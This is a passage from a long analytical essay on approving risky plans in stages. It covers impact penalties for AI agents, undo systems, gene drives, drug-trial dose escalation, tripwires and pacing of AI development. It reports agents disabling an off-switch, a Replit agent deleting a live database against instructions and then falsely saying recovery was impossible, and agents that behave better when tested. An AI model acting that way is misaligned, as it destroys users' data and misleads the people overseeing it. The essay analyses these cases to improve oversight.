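Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

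Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where R is now the task reward, λ sets the level of caution and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in these small worlds.

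The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent that is about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because an agent that stays on can achieve more. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent using relative reachability disabled the switch. An agent using the full version of attainable utility preservation did not, and it passed all five tests. But a version that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, still disabled the switch.

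Both methods are sensitive to the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | What the agent compares with | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | In a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
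| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent can ignore delayed effects unless it also simulates what happens next |

The rescued vase example shows approvers that restoring the earlier course of events can cause harm. The stepwise baseline avoids this, but doing nothing isn't always safe either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

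The larger problem is that the agent needs to know what its actions make possible. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out the effects of doing nothing and compared every pair of states, which isn't feasible beyond very small worlds. An approver who could simulate a novel strategy that well would have little need for reversibility as a proxy.

These formulas are now mostly of historical interest, but Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a similar penalty for modern agents. They replace the extra goals with scores from a panel of weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the panel's scores for that action and its scores for a designated safe option, and a weight λ determines how much the penalty counts. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it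 didn't, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, a harmful step raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step, which pushes the rate of harm towards 5%.

In a test with 300 programming tasks, some of the agent's proposed changes deliberately contained flaws. Without oversight, 55% of the changes it chose were flawed, and it solved 29% of the tasks. With a 5% target, the share of flawed changes fell to 5.0%, but the agent solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% if it always took the safe option. In a text-based game, however, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the score.

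Overman and Bayati's method still needs a harmless fallback and someone to find out whether each step did harm. They acknowledge that it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because it controls the long-run rate of harm. It also no longer measures whether anyone can undo the action.

### Undo systems for working agents

Developers usually make an agent's work reversible by keeping copies. A snapshot saves the state of a machine or database at one moment. Version control stores successive versions of files so people can return to an earlier one. An email program can also wait before sending a message so the user can cancel it.

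*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on such tools so that an agent could act first and a person could check the result afterwards. Checking a result is often much easier than reading the code that will produce it. Where an action can't be undone, the system limits the possible damage instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. The paper suggests that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

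*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which software can always roll back by deleting text, and changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort those changes into types and treat each differently. When their system books a holiday, it reserves the flight and hotel immediately, because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, if a later step fails. It holds the confirmation email until everything else has succeeded. It can also delay changes to local files until the end, then apply or discard them together.

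In a test of email sending, the system stopped all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. In customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a deliberately introduced fault, it finished 17 of 30 cleanly. Replaying from saved checkpoints finished 16, but it can't take back an email. Six other approaches each succeeded in at most 7% of tasks.

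These results depend on someone labelling each type of action correctly. If a developer marks an irreversible action as reversible, the system carries it out immediately. The automated check in Claude Code can likewise block only the irreversible commands it detects. Atomix checks only whether the work an email belongs to has finished, not whether the email is wise.

Being able to undo a step can also help agents do better work. STRATUS, a 2025 system that repairs failures in cloud services, reverses its own actions if they leave the service in a worse state. Its developers found that undoing actions was key to solving complex problems, because the system could safely try one repair, undo it and try another.

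*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier point in its work, with its files and context restored together and a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In 50 runs that had already got stuck, agents with rewind finished 30%, compared with 8% for agents that just kept trying. When the agent could rewind its context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, below the rate with no rewind. GPT-5.4 also did markedly worse with a safety check that reviewed each action beforehand than without one.

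In one task, an agent had to repair a library of astronomy software and preserve six deliberately broken test files. It ran a program in the wrong mode, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent without rewind made new broken files, but it failed because their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent with rewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

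But d was close to 1 in these tests, because each time an agent submitted its work, a program checked it against a hidden list of requirements and described the first one the work failed. Few companies have such a list for a novel strategy, so Zhuang and colleagues' results are better evidence of how well agents can recover from known mistakes than of whether anyone would notice an unfamiliar one.

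Rewinding also has limits. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or calls to other companies' services. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that the rewind function in Google's kit for building agents has a similar limit. Rewinding can even cause new harm. If an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a point before the payment, it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that demonstrated such double payments, and explains that the system needs a record of the outside actions already taken.

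Version control also has limits. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's entire history and recover coworkers' lost work. The lost work survives only in old versions that no branch of the project points to, and removing the passwords requires deleting such versions. An agent that removes the passwords before recovering the lost work permanently destroys that work.

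Few research systems offer any form of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to reverse external effects was even rarer.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told it not to make any more changes without permission. The agent then said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

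Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

The recovery worked because Lemkin was watching and the agent had not destroyed the saved copies. The agent's false claim that nobody could restore the data could have led a less stubborn user to give up. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for an approver, because an agent that wrongly calls its plan reversible may get permission to carry it out.

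An approver therefore needs better evidence than the agent's word. *POLAR* (2026) points out that existing undo systems for agents let people audit the rollback only after the agent has acted. For an important database, someone can restore the backup on a separate machine before approving the plan. This tests whether the backup works without requiring anyone to judge whether the plan is good.

### What a rollback leaves behind

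Patil and colleagues describe an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Even if the software can delete the message, it can't make the recipient forget it. People can sometimes compensate for such a leak without reversing it, for example by changing a leaked password so that the old one is useless, but this doesn't work for a leaked medical history.

People can also keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people reading reports about a warehouse fire learned that a cupboard had held paint and gas cylinders, then later read that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. If an agent sends customers a false warning about their accounts, a correction may not fully undo the warning's effect.

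Undoing a step may not restore trust. Lemkin got the database back, but still asked publicly how anyone could use the product for live systems if it ignored orders and deleted data.

Many small steps can also add up to a lasting change, even when each is easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling note that small changes can have a large cumulative effect. Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new system in 200 steps, and people have a 99% chance of being able to reverse each one. If failures are independent, the chance of reversing all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Meanwhile, the staff who understood the old system may leave, and other departments may build tools that depend on the new one. Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for when a technology becomes hard to change because many others rely on it.

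A rule that every step must be reversible doesn't prevent this. The approver also has to ask how long it would take to go back to the beginning, and ask again as the work proceeds. In this example, the company could keep the old system running until it has tested a full return.

### Gene drives

Some organisms can spread a change by themselves, so it is especially important to notice the change early. A gene drive is a genetic change that is inherited more often than usual. Normally, a parent passes one version of a gene to about half its offspring. A typical engineered drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

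If mating is random, copying is perfect and the gene drive doesn't harm its carriers, a drive with frequency q in one generation has frequency 1 − (1 − q)² in the next. Starting from 1%, it reaches about 8% after three generations, 28% after five, 72% after seven and 99% after nine. Real drives face resistance and other obstacles. Even so, when researchers at Imperial College London released a drive that disrupts female fertility into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes in 2018, the populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

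Scientists have proposed a second gene drive that would overwrite the first if something went wrong. The second drive would have to catch up with the first, would leave its own genetic material behind, and could not restore an ecosystem that had already changed. Others have designed drives that stop spreading after a limited number of generations. These don't reverse the harm either, but they limit how far it can spread.

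Institutions have mostly asked for caution before any release. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, though they supported laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. In 2018 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity called for a precautionary approach, with a risk assessment for each case and efforts to obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that might be affected.

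Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives eventually, began with a release that was much easier to stop. In 2019 it released genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. They were sterile and carried no gene drive, so the modification could not persist. When the country's government halted the project in August 2025, it could still reverse its approval because none of the mosquitoes released by then carried a drive.

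Waiting also causes irreversible harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and a successful gene drive release ten years from now would not save those who die before then. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delay when delay keeps the options open. Both releasing a gene drive and waiting can cause permanent losses, so an approver has to estimate which would be worse, and that again requires a forecast.

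## Approving one stage at a time

Target Malaria's release of sterile mosquitoes let researchers practise on something harmless without committing anyone to a gene drive. Approvers can divide many other plans into stages and commit to one at a time. One benefit of the first stage is the information it provides.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a project costs 10. It returns 20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns nothing. Approving the whole project has an expected value of

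0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4

so the approver should refuse. But suppose the first 1 of the 10 pays for a pilot that reveals whether the project will succeed. The approver then spends the remaining 9 only in the good case, and the expected value becomes

0.3 × (20 − 9) − 1 = 2.3

The project and its odds are the same, so the improvement of 6.3 comes from not spending 9 in the 70% of cases where the project would fail.

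Real pilots make mistakes. If a share f of failing projects pass the pilot, the approver wastes 9 on each of them, and the expected value drops to

2.3 − 6.3f

The value reaches zero when f is about 0.37. A pilot that misses a larger share of failures than that is worse than refusing the project. If it misses all of them, the value is −4, the same as with no pilot.

False alarms do less damage in this example. If a pilot wrongly rejects a share g of good projects, the approver loses 3.3g, so a pilot that never passed a bad project would be worth running even if it rejected two-thirds of the good ones.

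The approver also needs the evidence early. If they learn the result only after spending c of the 10, the expected value is 3 − 0.7c, which is positive only if c is below about 4.3. If a prototype can't reveal a fatal flaw until half the budget is spent, this project isn't worth starting.

Nobody knows the probability p that a novel strategy will succeed, but approvers don't always need to know it. Approving in stages beats approving everything at once by 9(1 − p)(1 − f), which is never negative. Someone inclined to say yes can therefore start with the pilot and lose nothing, as long as the pilot is part of the work anyway, causes no costly delay and rejects few good projects. Someone inclined to refuse needs a rough idea of p, because even a perfect pilot is worth its cost only if p is above 1/11.

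There is also a forecast hidden in f. Whoever relies on a pilot is predicting that the rest of the project will resemble it.

### How ARPA-E manages projects

Most public funders leave researchers alone after awarding a grant, but ARPA-E, the energy agency whose program directors can overrule reviewers, keeps making decisions about the projects it funds. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares this to companies' use of "real options", which are rights, but not obligations, to delay, shrink, expand or abandon a project later.

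Before work starts, the researchers and the program director agree on technical milestones. The researchers then report every quarter, and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. The researchers and the director can drop a milestone that turns out to be impossible, and the director may make the next one harder if the team reaches one easily.

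The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* gives figures from an analysis by Goldstein and Kearney. The average award was $2.3 million, and ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. An earlier count in Physics Today was 18 terminations among the first 362 projects. Goldstein and Kearney also found that at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database had no separate label for revised milestones.

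On average, ARPA-E raised project budgets by $0.2 million and let projects run half a year longer than planned. Azoulay and colleagues likewise found that expansions were more common than cuts, for both budgets and timelines.

Directors also tolerate bad quarters. About 39% of projects had at least one red rating, so ending every project at its first red rating would have stopped over six times as many as ARPA-E did. Some would have been stopped needlessly, since 34% of red ratings were followed by a better one in the next quarter.

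A later paper by the same researchers, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that project changes responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget was cut were also less likely to produce early results, such as publications or patents, than uncut projects of similar final size. This suggests that directors mostly cut the weaker projects, though cutting a project midway may also waste work the team can no longer finish.

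Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces the risk across the agency's projects. That seems right, but the milestones probably don't catch most failures. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the first acting leader of a similar health agency says the unofficial consensus is that around 5% to 30% of programs succeed. If at least 70% of ARPA-E's projects also fall short and ARPA-E ends only 6% early, over 90% of the failures pass every stage.

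This estimate is very rough because the 5% to 30% refers to whole programs and to the agencies' most ambitious aims. An f above 0.9 would ruin the project in the worked example, but ARPA-E can tolerate it if one success makes up for hundreds of failures. ARPA-E can also only use milestones to test what a team can measure within about three years, such as whether a battery holds its charge. It can't use them to test whether anyone will want to buy the battery in 2040.

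Some research has no good milestones. Azoulay and colleagues think this kind of management would be rather unsuitable for a project to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

Stopping is also unpleasant. The same former agency leader writes that governments tend never to end anything they have started, and that deciding to wind down a program is "the opposite of fun". Agencies also have reasons not to study their failures too closely, since doing so invites criticism. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the National Academies, in their latest evaluation of ARPA-E, ask the agency to share more of what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

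Even an approver who is willing to stop a project can overpay for it. Suppose a project will certainly return 20 once finished and is estimated to cost 10. After spending the 10, the team asks for another 12. Finishing would now gain 8, so the approver agrees. The team then asks for 12 more, and the approver agrees for the same reason. Both extensions were sensible when the approver granted them, but the project has cost 34 to return 20. A proposer who understands this can get a bad plan approved by making the first stage look cheap. One defence is to set a limit on total spending at the start and require a full review to exceed it.

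Approving a plan in stages also requires someone to judge the evidence from each stage. The US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects, divided them into phases, with independent assessments at key points to counter the bias of the people running the projects. Between January and June 2025, the office lost 85% of its staff, including all its independent assessors, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Projects in such an office can still reach the end of a phase, but no one is left to assess them independently.

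### The first people to take a drug

A first drug trial in humans has much stricter stages, because a mistake can harm someone's health. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes how researchers should plan such a trial. They write the stages into the trial's protocol, which regulators and an ethics committee approve before anyone takes the drug.

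To choose a drug's starting dose in people, researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. They also use tests on human cells and animals to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. For healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally be too low to produce the drug's intended effect. Researchers then usually reduce it further by a safety factor, which depends partly on how new the drug is and how relevant the animal tests are.

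In each group, one person normally receives the drug before the rest. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive the placebo at the same time. The researchers observe them for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are, then review all the data before dosing anyone else in the group. The agency expects this for every group, including those on higher doses, because a higher dose may have an effect that a lower one did not.

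**Limits on each increase.** The protocol states the largest permitted dose increase from one group to the next. Suppose a trial starts at 1 milligram, may go up to 64, and the drug becomes harmful at 20. If the dose doubles each time, the first harmful dose is 32 milligrams. If it quadruples, the trial needs half as many increases, but the first harmful dose is 64 milligrams, over three times the harmful level. The agency recommends smaller increases when the effect rises steeply with the dose. It also wants researchers to consider how reliably they could detect a harm before it became serious or irreversible.

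**A review between groups.** Researchers must treat each group and review its results before the next group starts. They should also recheck all the earlier groups, because if the decision to increase the dose depends on 48 hours of data, a volunteer who falls ill on the seventh day will appear only in a later review. The protocol can let researchers extend a review if they are worried about the data, but they always need new approval to shorten one.

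The protocol also limits how much of the drug may build up in a volunteer's body. The researchers compare this limit with the highest level in any one volunteer, so a group can reach it even when the group's average is below it. If they believe it would be safe to go further, they have to apply for approval again. A project team that kept asking for 12 more would reach a limit like this.

The protocol also says what must stop the dosing at once, a subject in itself.

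These stages still use forecasts. The starting dose is a prediction from animals and cells, and the size of each increase depends on an estimate of how the effect will grow. But an error in either should first show up in one person on a dose slightly higher than the last. A weakness is that the drug's sponsor, which has reasons to be optimistic, is responsible for defining how uncertain the drug's effects are. The agency asks sponsors only to consider including independent experts in the group that decides whether to continue.

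### TGN1412

The agency wrote the first version of this guideline in 2007, a year after a disastrous trial in London, and revised it after a volunteer died in a 2016 French trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. The London trial tested TGN1412, an antibody that activates certain immune cells. Its developers hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Relative to body weight, the dose was 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated. Staff dosed the volunteers about 10 minutes apart.

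The first symptoms took about an hour to appear. Within 90 minutes all six men who had received the drug were having a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were critically ill, with several organs failing. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The trial dosed one volunteer ahead of the rest, but this did not protect the others. When a harm takes an hour to appear and the doses are 10 minutes apart, five more people can receive the drug before the first one feels anything. Each dose was a new stage in name only, because it was given before the previous one had produced any evidence. The reaction affected all six men (f = 1 in the worked example), so watching a single volunteer for a day would have been enough to reveal it.

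A stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Nobody can say how long that is without knowing what the harm will be. Researchers can set a sensible minimum by looking at how long the drug stays in the body and how long its effects last. But no observation period is long enough to catch every harm, and a drug that causes cancer after ten years will pass any first trial.

Stages also have to be big enough to reveal harm. If a drug harms one person in 100, there is a 94% chance that it will harm no one in a group of six. That is one reason drugs go through larger and larger trials before they reach the public.

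### Stages for an AI agent

Companies can introduce an agent in much the same way. They can give it short tasks before long ones, let it work on test copies before live systems, and release it to a few users before everyone. Each step can catch some problems but will miss others.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Whether the agent follows instructions and uses its tools competently | Mistakes that build up over a long task |
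| A test copy of the system | Deleted records, crashes and wrong totals | The reactions of customers and other companies |
| A limited release | Complaints and harm in real use | Rare harms, slow harms and harms that need many users |

Short tasks tend to make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of one-hour tasks, and a 40-hour project consists of 40 such tasks in a row. If any failure spoils the result and failures are independent, the agent will finish only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of projects correctly. The rate will be higher if the agent repairs its own mistakes and lower if its mistakes lead to more mistakes.

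To merge two customer databases, the company could first run the whole merge on copies, then move only 100 real customers. If the merge has damaged the billing records, nobody will find out until the next bills go out three weeks later. Someone who had learned only the technical lesson from the copies might watch the 100 customers for a day, see no errors and move the rest. Moving another group of customers each day would repeat the mistake of the London trial.

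The company should therefore wait for at least one full billing cycle. If an agent switches off a server that looks idle because the payroll system uses it only on Fridays, that stage should last at least a week. An approver can often find these cycles by asking how often each business process runs, which is much easier than predicting what the agent will break. Few companies will wait a year for annual events such as tax returns, but they can run the tax software on the merged test copy.

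A company can test an agent faster than a drug, because it can run the same agent on thousands of copies of a system at once and learn in an afternoon what would take years with human volunteers. But this speeds up only the evidence that comes from computers. Evidence about how customers react to their bills still takes as long to collect as before, because customers read their bills once a month.

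### Harm that appears only at scale

Some harms don't exist in a small trial, however long it lasts. Suppose an agent books Friday dinners in a town with 500 restaurant tables. To give each user a choice, it reserves three tables and cancels two an hour before dinner. In a trial with 20 users, it holds 60 tables and releases 40. The restaurants can easily fill those 40, and the users are delighted.

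With 200 users, the agent tries to hold 600 tables, which is more than the town has. Everyone else finds the restaurants fully booked, and at dinner time about 300 tables are empty. For this harm, f is 1, because nothing noticeable went wrong in the trial.

Drug researchers have less of this problem, since one patient's pill seldom changes how another's works. Antibiotics are an exception because they can breed resistant bacteria. Agents share websites, markets and computer systems with everyone else, so a limited release gives weaker evidence about an agent than about most drugs.

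A limit on each increase helps here as well. If the release grows from 20 users to 40 and then 80, the restaurants will probably notice the late cancellations before all the tables in town are booked. The approver can also ask how much of a shared supply the agent takes for each user, multiply that by the planned number of users and compare the result with the total supply. That calculation would have shown the problem before the trial began, but only if someone had thought of tables as a shared supply.

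Limited releases also give rare harms little chance to appear. If an agent badly harms one user in 10,000, a release to 1,000 users has a 90% chance of harming nobody, and a general release to a million users will then harm about 100.

An agent that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves better then than in live use, can pass every stage, which pushes f towards 1 however many stages there are.

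### How fast the evidence ages

Unlike a drug, an AI agent may change during its trials, because companies keep replacing the models that agents run on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how quickly these models improve.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research, METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

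At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. Suppose a company spends six months testing an agent that can handle four-hour tasks. By the end, comparable new agents can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long, or nearly 13 hours. After a year, they can handle tasks about 10 times as long.

The company must then choose between the agent it tested, which is now well behind its competitors' agents, and a new one it has hardly tested. The old agent's test results are some evidence about the new one if the developer trained both in a similar way. But a more capable agent may find strategies that the old one never tried, including ways of gaming a reward, and the approver most needed evidence about those strategies.

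METR's measure doesn't show how quickly agents become dangerous. Most of its tasks involve software, and agents fail half their attempts at tasks as long as the horizon. If the chance of failing is the same for every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Someone approving changes to a live payment system should care much more about the 24-minute figure than the 27-hour one. Under the same assumption, the 24-minute figure would also double every 3.6 months.

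Faster testing can help only up to a point, because better models won't shorten the three weeks before the bills go out. As new models come out more often, more of the important harms will take longer to appear than the approver is willing to wait. It would be sensible for companies to treat a new model as a new proposal and repeat at least the stages that take little time or money.

### Making AI developers wait

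AI developers face a version of this problem because they use their models to help build the next ones, so a flaw in one model could affect its successor before anyone finds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He argues that the size of the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

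Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes how Anthropic has also adopted a shorter wait of 14 days without a law requiring it. The company has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

This is a staged commitment in which each model is a stage. A great advantage is that nobody has to predict what the new model will do. The wait gives outsiders and the company's staff time to look for problems while people still do the work of building the next model, with help from older ones.

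Some objections concern who is proposing the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. This objection is stronger against the voluntary 14 days than against a law, which would take the decision away from Anthropic. But it is still a reason for someone other than the leading companies to choose how long the wait is and which models it covers.

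A wait of 60 to 90 days is hard to justify, because nobody knows how long a flaw in a model takes to appear. Some flaws would show up in the first week of testing, but others might become visible only when the next model is finished. In that case even 90 days would be too short, for the same reason that 10 minutes was too short in London. Fourteen days seems mostly symbolic, though it may be enough to repeat a standard set of tests.

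A developer that waits alone would also lose some ground to its rivals. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by 46% in 60 days and by 77% in 90, but the developer would fall behind by less than that, since it could still sell its new model and continue its research with the old one. A law would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against developers in other countries.

A developer might also avoid the wait by making several modest improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger". A law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a full wait, much as the guideline dose at a nuclear plant limits the total effect of many small changes.

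Even a well-chosen waiting period helps only if someone tests the model during it and a bad result can extend it. Amodei's plan includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Without those, a developer could leave the model untouched for 90 days and then proceed having learned nothing.

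## Fixing in advance what will halt the work

Someone has to decide how bad a result must be to extend a waiting period or stop a project. Setting a tripwire means making that decision before the work begins. Halfway through, people have spent the money and want the plan to work, so they often find the decision hard and may explain away a warning that would have worried them at the start.

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds. A tripwire for this has five parts:

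- what it measures: the total refunded that day
- the threshold: £5,000
- how often something reads the measure: after every refund
- who reads it: the payment system, which the agent can't change
- what happens when it fires: refunds stop until a manager has looked at them

A weakness in any one part can make the others useless. If the payment system checked the total only at midnight, an agent issuing a £50 refund every second could pay out £4.3 million before the £5,000 limit had any effect.

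Whoever sets this limit has to guess where harm would show up, even though they don't have to predict the agent's behaviour. For example, a limit on refunds won't stop an agent that wrongly refuses them.

### The trial in Rennes

On 17 January 2016, a healthy volunteer died after taking BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company BIAL, in a trial in Rennes, France. Biotrial, a company that runs trials for drug makers, conducted the study. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues compared the researchers' actions with the protocol that the French regulator had approved.

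In each group of eight volunteers, six received the drug and two a placebo. In the first part of the trial, each person took a single dose. The dose rose from 0.25 milligrams in the first group to 100 milligrams in the eighth. In the second part, volunteers took a dose every day for ten days. The regulator approved both parts together, before anyone had taken the drug. If BIAL had applied for the second part separately, it would have had to present the results of the first.

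The approved protocol gave no doses for the second part. The researchers would choose them after evaluating safety and the "available" blood results from earlier groups, which show how much of the drug stays in the body. The ethics committee asked what volunteers would learn about how the researchers chose the doses. It was assured that volunteers would be told their dose, which doesn't answer the question.

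The first four groups in this part took 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams a day, and the fifth took 50. According to a French expert committee, 5 milligrams was already enough to block the enzyme the drug targets. But a French news site later reported that the volunteer who died had told his partner the team expected too little effect at 40 milligrams.

The check on blood results was weak because it covered only "available" results. The 50-milligram group started just 18 days after the 20-milligram group ended, too soon to take the earlier group's blood results into account. In practice, the researchers used results from two groups back, so they chose 50 milligrams using blood data from people who had taken 10. This was especially risky because the drug stayed in the body longer at higher doses.

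There had also been a possible warning when two volunteers in the 10-milligram group each had blurred vision twice. The trial's safety committee, which didn't have to include anyone independent, decided that the drug was not the cause and let the next group start. *Le Figaro* later reported that a brain scan showed one of the two volunteers had had a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial.

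On 10 January, the fifth day at 50 milligrams, one volunteer developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and was in hospital by evening. A second volunteer had symptoms that day. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the rest of the group their sixth dose. The first volunteer fell into a coma later that morning, and Biotrial and BIAL suspended the group that day. Of the five other people taking the drug, four developed symptoms and went to hospital, and the fifth went as a precaution. They had already taken five doses, so we can't know how many would have stayed well without the sixth.

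The protocol did include criteria for not raising the dose further, but only as a guideline. One was a severe drug-related reaction "of the same character" in at least four people in a group. Three others, covering laboratory results, vital signs and heart traces, required a significant change in at least six people. Only six people in each group took the drug, so these three could be met only if all six had such a change.

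The guideline covered only increases in the dose. Having one person in hospital did not meet any of its conditions, and even if it had, the guideline would not have required staff to withhold the next morning's dose from the others.

### How many cases should stop a trial

The chance that such a rule fires is easy to calculate. If each of six people independently has a probability p of a severe reaction, the chance of at least m reactions is

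P(X ≥ m) = Σₖ₌ₘ⁶ C(6, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of six. When p is 0.5, all 64 combinations of people with and without a reaction are equally likely, and 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 of them include at least four reactions. The Rennes rule would therefore fire only 34% of the time for a drug that severely harms half the people who take it.

| Reactions needed to halt | If the drug harms 50% | If it harms 20% | If 1% fall ill by chance |
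|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 74% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 89% | 34% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 34% | 1.7% | almost never |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.006% | almost never |

These figures overstate how easily the Rennes rule could be met, because it also required the reactions to be of the same kind. Severe reactions in four volunteers would not have met it if each reaction was of a different kind.

The last column of the table shows why investigators might not want to stop a trial at the first case. Volunteers sometimes fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug. The Rennes trial had 13 groups with six people taking the drug in each. If each person had a 1% chance of an unrelated severe illness, a rule that halts the trial at one case would stop 54% of such trials, even if the drug were harmless. A rule that requires two cases in the same group would stop about 2%.

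The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline for first trials in humans after the death in the Rennes trial. The guideline says that dosing in a trial with healthy volunteers should stop immediately after one *serious* reaction, a category that includes death and admission to hospital, or after two people in a group have *severe* but non-serious reactions, whether or not they affect the same organ. A reaction counts if the drug may have caused it. Staff in the Rennes trial, by contrast, could ignore a reaction if it was obviously unrelated to the drug.

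Under the 2017 rule, the sixth dose should not have gone ahead. The duty doctor who sent the first volunteer to hospital had asked whether the drug might be responsible, so a link was at least possible. Before the next planned dose, the sponsor should also tell researchers and participants about a serious reaction.

A false alarm under this rule need not cause much disruption. The protocol must state whether each stop is final or temporary, and researchers can restart without new approval if their review stays within conditions already in the protocol. Because restarting is this easy, it makes sense to halt after very few cases.

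### Looking at the results more than once

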